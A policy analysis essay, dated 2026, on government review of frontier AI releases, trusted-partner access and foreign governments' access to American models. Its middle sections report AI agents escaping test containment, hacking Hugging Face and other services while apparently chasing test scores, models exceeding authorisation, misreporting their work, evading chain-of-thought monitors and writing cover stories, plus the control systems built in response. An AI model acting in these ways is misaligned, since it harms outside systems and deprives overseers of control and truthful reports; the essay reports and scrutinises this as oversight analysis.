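The process also went further than the order. The order describes government access before trusted partners receive a model, and GPT-5.6 roughly followed that sequence, with a month of previews for officials before 26 June. But GPT-5.6 then went through a second round of tests while the partners were using it and the public was waiting. The order does not describe this second round, which was the one that affected the public launch.

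The benefit of the delay is harder to judge. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive". The 13-day delay was worthwhile if the changes closed a serious gap in the safeguards, but if they were minor, the government kept a useful model from the public and gained mainly reassurance. Outsiders would need test results from before and after the changes to tell which was the case.

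### Who picks the first users?

Under the order, a company and the government will "collaborate" to choose trusted partners, but the order does not specify who decides if they disagree. The two sides were still negotiating in early July. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the talks covered benchmarks and timelines for new models, and who could have access to them.

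On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its two unnamed sources were talking about early access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and says the government was doing this through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

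Two earlier cases make CNBC's account plausible. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to organisations on an approved list, which he could change at any time, and Altman's memo described customer-by-customer approval for GPT-5.6. These cases show that officials could reject partners in June. But Lutnick withdrew the export controls behind the list four days later, and the GPT-5.6 approvals were for a preview that lasted less than two weeks. To establish whether officials kept that power for later models, we would have to rely on CNBC's sources or see the unpublished framework.

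There are reasonable arguments for giving the government a say. Intelligence agencies may know that a customer has ties to a hostile state when the AI company does not, as officials claimed in the dispute over SK Telecom's access to Mythos. CISA may know which water company or hospital network has the weakest defences. The AI company knows more about which customers have the staff to use the model well and keep their accounts secure, so a good list would draw on what both the government and the company know.

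How much power this gives the government depends on how it takes part. If officials can only remove names, the company still decides which organisations to consider. If they can also add names, the company may have to serve organisations it distrusts. If they can do both without giving reasons, they can reward allies. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that grants early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one.

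A more ordinary and more likely unfairness is that early users can fix their software before criminals get similar tools and build products on the new model before their competitors. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the list of roughly 100 approved organisations an industrial policy without accountability, because the government has published no criteria for joining it. She expects that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. If the criteria were public, an excluded hospital could at least find out what it needed to improve.

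### The framework finished in August

The administration met its deadline. An official said in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

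In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent criticisms, but the White House could answer these factual questions without settling any policy argument.

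There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. If companies knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them while leaving its general hacking ability intact. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous and which methods it already understands. Even De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and thinks security review before release is reasonable in principle.

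Keeping the rest of the process secret is much harder to justify. A foreign hacker gains nothing from knowing how many days a review can last or which official hears an appeal. De Mooy points to the older export rules for encryption and computer hardware, under which the government published the technical thresholds that made a product subject to control but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without learning how the government would examine its product.

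AI thresholds are harder to publish because hacking ability has no simple unit like the length of an encryption key. A limit on the computing used in training would be simpler, but De Mooy notes that more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and that further training can give a finished model new skills without taking it over the limit. She suggests using a public measure only to decide which models need a closer look. The classified tests would then identify the dangerous ones. Some harmless models would face a review, but every developer would know in advance whether to expect one.

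De Mooy also wants a time limit on reviews, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons. This would protect companies from indefinite delay and force officials to decide whether their doubts were serious enough to defend. But a busy agency might run out of time to review a dangerous model. The proposal therefore depends on officials having enough testers and a suitable legal power, and the dispute over the Fable order suggests that export controls are poorly suited to this.

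She also asks for written reasons, a right of appeal and yearly statistics on the number, length and results of reviews. But the government seems to have become less open. According to De Mooy, within days of the June order the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If so, the public lost a source of independent information just as government testing became more important.

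The framework has also been kept more secret from some developers than from others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House previewed the framework to a selected group of technology companies, while smaller and open-source developers generally had no part in those conversations. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies while their competitors have to guess at the rules.

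This complaint is fair up to a point. A company that has read the framework can design its safeguards and schedule its launch to fit, and it can probably afford to send engineers to Washington for weeks, as OpenAI did, while a start-up can do neither. But few small companies build models nearly as good at hacking as Mythos, so most would never face a review. The disadvantage matters most for small or open-source developers that are catching up with the leaders, because they must decide whether to spend heavily on a model without knowing whether the government will object to its release.

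The executive order does not exempt models with downloadable weights, because it defines a covered model by what the model can do, not by how people obtain it. If the secret framework does exempt them, it leaves out the one kind of release that a company cannot reverse. If it covers them, a 30-day review before trusted partners receive the model is of limited use, because the important decision comes later, when the developer publishes the weights. Officials might have good reasons for either approach, but open-source developers need to know which one applies.

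Congress may force the administration and companies to make some of this public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that their leaders have promised broad oversight of technology companies and the administration. From January, their committees will be able to demand documents, though the administration will probably resist handing over classified ones.

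### GPT-6 Astra and later releases

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's next major model after the framework was finished. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it was the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. Axios reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen those limits for some users through Daybreak.

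This resembles what Anthropic did in June, when it gave Mythos 5 to partners and a more heavily protected version of the same model to everyone else. This approach gives the public most of a model's benefits while limiting access to the capabilities that worry officials most. It also depends heavily on the public version's safeguards, because a universal jailbreak would give everyone the capabilities meant for the small group.

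The restrictions do not show what the government asked for. OpenAI might have limited a model it considered a critical cyber risk even if no official had been involved. The same difficulty applies to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September with restricted initial access, and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved Astra's planned October release after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. That finding was reason enough to shelve the release without a government refusal.

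Outsiders learned about the government's role in the release of GPT-5.6 because OpenAI and its chief executive complained about it. They cannot count on such complaints for every model. The executive order does not require the NSA director to publish a list of covered models, and a company that has agreed to a restriction may prefer to present it as its own idea. If the framework works smoothly, its influence on releases will become harder to see.

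The administration has added another set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, its AI task force met six companies that had signed an accord on internal controls, and they agreed on deadlines, including one for hiring outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines are for steps in how the companies monitor their own models, and the commitments do not include a procedure for approving a release.

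### Is the review voluntary?

On paper, government review is voluntary. *United States*, a guide by the lawyer Tam for AI developers and their business partners, describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary and notes that proposals in Congress for mandatory evaluations have not become law. The White House also says review is voluntary whenever reporters write about approval. Altman, who had been through the process, called it "very productive" and said that both sides would learn how to improve it.

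Critics answer that companies had just seen the government impose export controls on Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos. The Center for American Progress argues that those controls implicitly threaten every later model, and so give officials what amounts to a licensing system. On this view, requests to limit a release are voluntary only in name, because companies that refuse could face similar controls.

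Such a threat could work even if officials seldom carried it out. Suppose that complying with a request costs a company 13 days of sales and that an export control order would cost it 100 days. Complying is then cheaper if the chance of an order if it refuses is above 13%. If the company expected the order to last only 19 days, as Fable's shutdown did, the chance would have to be above about 68%. When Altman told his staff about the limited preview, Fable had been offline for 12 days and Lutnick's letter had set no end date, so refusing looked more expensive than it does in hindsight.

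The Fable order cannot fully explain the companies' cooperation, because some of it began earlier. OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic lost its models, according to Axios' source, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had accepted tests a month earlier. Sources at leading companies had already told Axios in May that they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". They also wanted to get defensive tools to the people who protect computer systems. The Fable order probably made an existing worry more concrete, and may explain why OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval when it had expected something milder.

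Altman's praise is weak evidence of whether he felt threatened, because a chief executive who needs the government's goodwill for his next launch will usually speak kindly of it either way. His complaints are more informative because they risked some of that goodwill. They show that OpenAI felt free to criticise the process in public, though it was also doing what officials had asked. On CNBC, Altman drew the lesson that a company needs to be confident in its safety claims "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

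The Center's argument has weaknesses too. The Center treats the reported green light for GPT-5.6 as formal approval, but the report relies on one unnamed source and the White House disputed it. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The threat is so effective because companies cannot tell what evidence officials would need to restrict a model. If officials acted only on good evidence of danger, a company with a safe model would have little to fear from saying no. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the policy as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

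As long as companies comply, outsiders can't tell whether they agree with officials or fear them. If a company refused a request, released its model and suffered no penalty, that would be good evidence for the government's account. A new export control order after a refusal would support the critics, unless officials could show that the model was unusually dangerous.

For a company, an informal system can be worse than a licensing law. A law would normally set out what the company had to prove, require a written decision and let it appeal to a court. A company that receives a "voluntary" request gets none of these, because officially the government has decided nothing. The company can still refuse, but it has to guess what will happen if it does.

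## Does holding back a release contain the danger?

The executive order, the lists of trusted partners and the request to delay GPT-5.6 all concern who outside a company may use a model, and when. They don't stop the company from training the model, testing it or using it for its own work. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often with software tools.) No customer took part in the test, so withholding the agents from customers would not have prevented the break-in.

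### Tests that reached real systems

To measure how good the agents were at hacking, OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards, but it meant to keep them off the internet. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents got around those limits, set up unauthorised communication channels, and entered Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

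METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. It reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test was scored. This fits a known weakness of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by trial and error and rewarded for good results. The model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers never intended.

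The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Until then, it could not have told the authorities who was responsible, even if it had been fully honest. OpenAI later explained part of the problem in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

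Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during tests with faulty settings, according to the Anadolu Agency. Harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The earliest test was in April. Between then and the disclosure, officials banned exports of Mythos 5, negotiated over it and accepted Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report malicious activity.

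If Anthropic knew in June about any of the breaches, officials made those decisions without knowing a directly relevant fact, which would damage trust in the company's honesty. If it didn't know, its monitoring had missed real break-ins for weeks or months, which would damage trust in its competence. Officials can't tell which happened from the date of the announcement. They would need to know when Anthropic's staff first saw the evidence.

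Late disclosure also makes a company's silence less informative. Officials can take a quiet month as a mildly good sign if companies usually report serious problems within days. But if reports arrive three months late, officials can't infer anything from a quiet month and have to treat the company as cautiously as if it never reported at all.

In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. If OpenAI told the affected agencies at the time, the delay in telling the public should matter less to those agencies. But other governments and customers had to judge OpenAI's safety claims that summer without knowing about the probing.

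Also in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration mistake to reach a chatbot outside the company. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says its own monitoring caught this. That is an improvement on July, when the victim went public first. But the containment of OpenAI's research systems had failed again, about a month after the company announced stricter measures.

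### What companies do with unreleased models

Companies also use their unreleased models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on "privileged tasks", which shape a company's own research or systems. These include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's own development, after a 24-hour period of tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend.

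A model with this kind of access can do damage that it could not do through a customer's account. If it is misaligned, or an intruder controls it, it could distort safety research, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Staff could also misuse it, and outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

Officials have often learned about such models because companies chose to tell them. In March 2026, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos, then unreleased, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. A month later, Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) reported that AI companies were becoming less open as their models became more powerful, and that the federal government didn't require them to be transparent. California and New York do require confidential summaries of the risks from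 internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that California's law doesn't specify what companies should disclose about internal models.

They propose questions about an internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and give priority to four of them:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do the model's abilities differ from those of public models?
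- What safeguards does the company apply to it?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Lower down, the list includes how long models work without human direction, how much computing power they use and how many employees have access. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors.

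An accurate answer to the safeguards question before July could have revealed that OpenAI did not monitor every run with tools. But the proposal covers models that do privileged work for the company, which may not include an agent taking a hacking test. A reporting rule would have to explicitly include models under test to be sure of covering the kind of activity that led to the Hugging Face breach.

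Companies have reasons to resist reporting, since a report could reveal research plans to competitors or help an attacker get past the safeguards it describes. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reports would solve most of these problems. But they acknowledge that a company forced to publish what it finds may search less thoroughly for problems, and that companies could speed up if they learn that a rival is progressing faster internally.

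Outsiders would also struggle to check the reports. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This seems optimistic, since a false record endangers a company only if someone eventually finds out what happened inside the company.

Direct access offers better evidence. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an assessment it has published. Embedded evaluators could make such access continuous. But a company that can refuse further access still has considerable control over what outsiders learn.

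### AI that speeds up AI research

A company can use a model it never releases to build a better one. If this works well, holding back releases would do little to slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, and outsiders would see a larger jump when the company next released a model.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, meaning that Claude does most of the work while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company had earlier reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues.

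A fourfold rise in staff productivity speeds up research by less than four times if part of the work doesn't depend on staff. Suppose a project's time is split evenly between staff work and waiting for training runs. If staff finish their half in a quarter of the time, the project takes 62.5% as long, so research is only 1.6 times as fast. The real speedup depends on what else limits the work, which Anthropic's figure doesn't measure.

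OpenAI uses a different measure. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical" on the company's own scale. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this rating from OpenAI's system card, which describes the model and its test results.

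Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more cautious claim the same month. In a footnote to his essay, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wrote that progress in the first stage of training had sped up steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing and only partly because of automation. He also wrote that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. He expected that AI research could bring a rush of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027".

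All these figures come from companies that benefit from looking advanced, and no two of them measure the same thing. Pachocki's footnote is the most believable, because he credits automation with less than an advertisement would. Together, the figures support the claim that AI now does a substantial part of the work at these companies, but they don't establish how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

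### Pauses and withheld models

The companies held some things back in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. But research continued, including smaller training runs and evaluations.

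OpenAI also told the administration that it would delay Astra because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official said the company had done so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing work on one of its models over such concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February.

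OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system detects a probable breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the activity.

In November OpenAI added Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job from its model. The software running the model checks whether the job still has permission before each new piece of output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe. If Control Room fails, all requests to the models also fail.

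OpenAI says Control Room stops a job within 35 seconds of a person or a monitoring program ordering the stop. That does not include the time needed to notice a problem, which was days in July. CIOL notes that OpenAI has given no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many alarms were false.

OpenAI paused training again after the September incident. The Insider reports that training restarted on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said in mid-November that training had resumed "only recently". Outsiders can't easily tell how long even a well-publicised pause lasted.

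OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by then, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. Less than two months later, on 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so they don't show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that led it to shelve GPT-6.1.

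A week after that release, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) reported a much deeper disagreement inside both companies. More than two dozen unnamed sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones.

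The number of sources makes it likely that these arguments are real, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the models are. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to reporters. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that a less powerful model had become better at evading monitors. That gives the alarm some public support, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that nobody can control the unreleased models.

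OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company announced a general halt to releases, and that Anthropic had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

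### Is restraint evidence of trustworthiness?

A company that gives up sales to avoid a danger sends a costly signal, in Spence's sense, that it is careful, because a careless company would be less willing to do the same. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 while it was competing with Anthropic for business customers and preparing to raise money, so the delay probably cost it something.

But the signal is harder to interpret than the one in Spence's example. Business customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved GPT-6.1 too. A company might also withhold a model because it is too expensive to run, or because it is worth more as a research tool than as a product. And if staff still use the model internally at full strength, the company has given up much less than it seems.

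To confirm that OpenAI acted out of caution, an outsider would want to see the release plan from before the decision, the test results that changed it, and results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests. Records of internal use would show whether OpenAI also restricted its own staff's use of GPT-6.1. For the training pauses, the best evidence would be a written standard that OpenAI set before it stopped and met before it restarted, because a company that sets the standard afterwards can always choose one it has already met.

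OpenAI voluntarily released one kind of internal record. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes measurements of how well the company's models, including unreleased ones, predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, a word or part of a word, so lower is better. On the logarithmic scale he used, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. If the logarithm is the usual natural one, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. The later model began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but said OpenAI does not know what they will be.

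He argued that developers should agree on limits to these scores and not exceed them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI disclosed its figures first even though they help its competitors, which makes the disclosure more convincing than a general statement about safety. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports praise from two METR employees. But outsiders can't reproduce the numbers without the models and the test text.

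GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Pachocki suggested using other measurements as well, but according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), his proposal does not specify what improvement in monitoring would let companies pass the limit, or who would verify it.

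### Who has the model while the public waits?

The case for withholding a dangerous model is still strong. Criminals can't use a model they can't reach, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. It can also stop a research job within a minute if somebody notices the problem, but it can't take back harmful answers that customers already have. If a model can deceive the people who built it, ordinary businesses will probably be worse at noticing the deception.

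But the risk that remains inside the company changes the government's calculation. In the earlier made-up example, general release of a model with a 20% chance of causing a loss of 90 was worth −10, and blocking it was worth zero, assuming a blocked model does no harm. If half the possible loss would come from the company's own use, blocking is worth −9, which is hardly better than general release. The government would then gain more from better safeguards inside the company than from a ban on release.

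Withholding a model also limits its use to a few companies, their chosen partners and perhaps some government agencies. These users could get new scientific results, better software and warnings of security flaws before anyone else. Charnock and colleagues list the concentration of power within AI companies and misuse by insiders among the concerns about internal deployment. An intelligence agency with its own access may have little reason to press for wider release.

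Defenders without access can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems before an intruder or another company's model does. Researchers without access can't study the faults of the most capable systems. In November, a mathematician presented a proof, produced with an unreleased version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. According to Exame, the volunteer communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it. They didn't need access to the model to do so, but they couldn't judge the model's safety from the proof.

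Elected officials have the same difficulty. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said after Mills' report that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. Testimony would help Congress judge how serious the internal disagreements are, but members would also need the test results to decide which employees are right.

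Some people would keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell limited products based on them, for example in science or mathematics. A hospital could then get help with a diagnosis without being able to use the same model for a cyberattack. This would give the public some of the benefits, but Business Today's *Stop training new models* notes that internal testing and use would still carry risks. The companies would also decide which uses to offer, and could keep the most profitable ones for themselves.

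## What happens to users and governments outside the United States?

A foreign government can use or test an American frontier model only if the company offers it and the US government allows it, so good relations with the company are not enough. In June 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the US government cut off users in countries that had no part in it.

The directive of 12 June shut out foreign staff at American companies and, according to Chatham House, people who defend computer networks for America's international partners. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. OpenAI also limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to the United States, as AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported, but the preview lasted less than two weeks, so foreign customers waited only briefly. Foreign organisations waited much longer for Mythos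 5.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

Most of the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview in April were American, although UK AISI could also test it, and the EU's institutions had to ask for access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure.

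Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the talks had turned to how ENISA could use the model securely. It was also unsettled how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic had to trust ENISA not to let the model leak, while ENISA had to trust Anthropic with whatever the company might learn about weaknesses in European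 networks.

The export controls followed, and Chatham House writes that the EU lost its access within days of the offer. The terms were still unsettled, so the EU probably lost a promise of access, not a working account. After Fable 5 came back on 1 July, a student in Lisbon could use it while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to months of argument over the type and scope of access, which the White House's restrictions complicated. This suggests the talks would have been slow even without the June directive. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not get it.

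ENISA got OpenAI's model much faster. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, little more than a week after OpenAI began the release. The difference may be due to OpenAI's better relations with Washington or its greater eagerness to please Brussels. But the products may not be comparable, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while Mythos 5 has relaxed safeguards. It is unclear which version of Astra ENISA received.

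Access to powerful AI models will improve European security only if people fix the flaws the models find. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that, in a survey for ENISA's 2026 assessment, 45% of companies that manage other organisations' computer systems took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. ENISA kept its rating of the cyber threat to the EU at "substantial", but that rating did not yet include AI's effect.

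### Britain's tests depend on consent

UK AISI has tested more American models than any other foreign government body involved in these events. It gets access before release under voluntary agreements with the developers and cannot demand a model. This arrangement worked from the joint tests of 2024 until the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026.

Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI later published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Some suspected that Anthropic had acted at the administration's request, but nobody had confirmed this, according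 to a Financial Times report relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. The week before, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

The suspicion looked more plausible later that month, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models. Unnamed sources told Politico that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until a US review was complete. However, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. Either the request came after that test, or officials had not applied the same rule to both companies.

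There is a reasonable case for letting American testers go first, since officials may want to know whether a model is unusually dangerous before sending it to another country's laboratory, even an ally's. But if the company launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to find a flaw before the public gets the model. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did in 2024.

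The White House seems to have changed its mind quickly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he was confident in the arrangement but said anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

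Americans also lose information about a model when AISI cannot test it. AISI has published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, while the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign institutes weakens the evidence and the cooperation that governments would need in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash caused by AI.

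### Carney's warning and the G7

Two days after the June directive, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters in Ireland that the loss of Mythos and Fable showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few models. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but countries would be at fault if they accepted it and failed to diversify (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He compared the problem to the 2008 financial crisis, when losses spread between institutions that depended on one another, and called for "redundancy and diversity" (Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026). Carney also said that Canadian and American officials were exchanging information well, so a government can lose access to a model even when it is on good terms with Washington.

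Carney reportedly repeated the warning to other leaders at the G7 summit in France, which began the next day. The leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to unnamed sources in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), which first reported the discussion. A diplomat said partners would have to pass a formal check that they posed no threat to national security, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*.

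The partners could be countries or companies, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). If Washington approved whole countries, a French hospital would not need its own vetting, but neither would a French company with worrying foreign ties. In the SK Telecom dispute, US officials objected to one of South Korea's largest companies even though the country is an American ally. If Washington approved companies one by one, it could catch such cases, but it would also decide which of its allies' businesses got the best tools.

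European leaders appealed mostly to American interests. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, pointed out that the European and American financial systems are connected, so a successful attack on a European bank could hurt American ones. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

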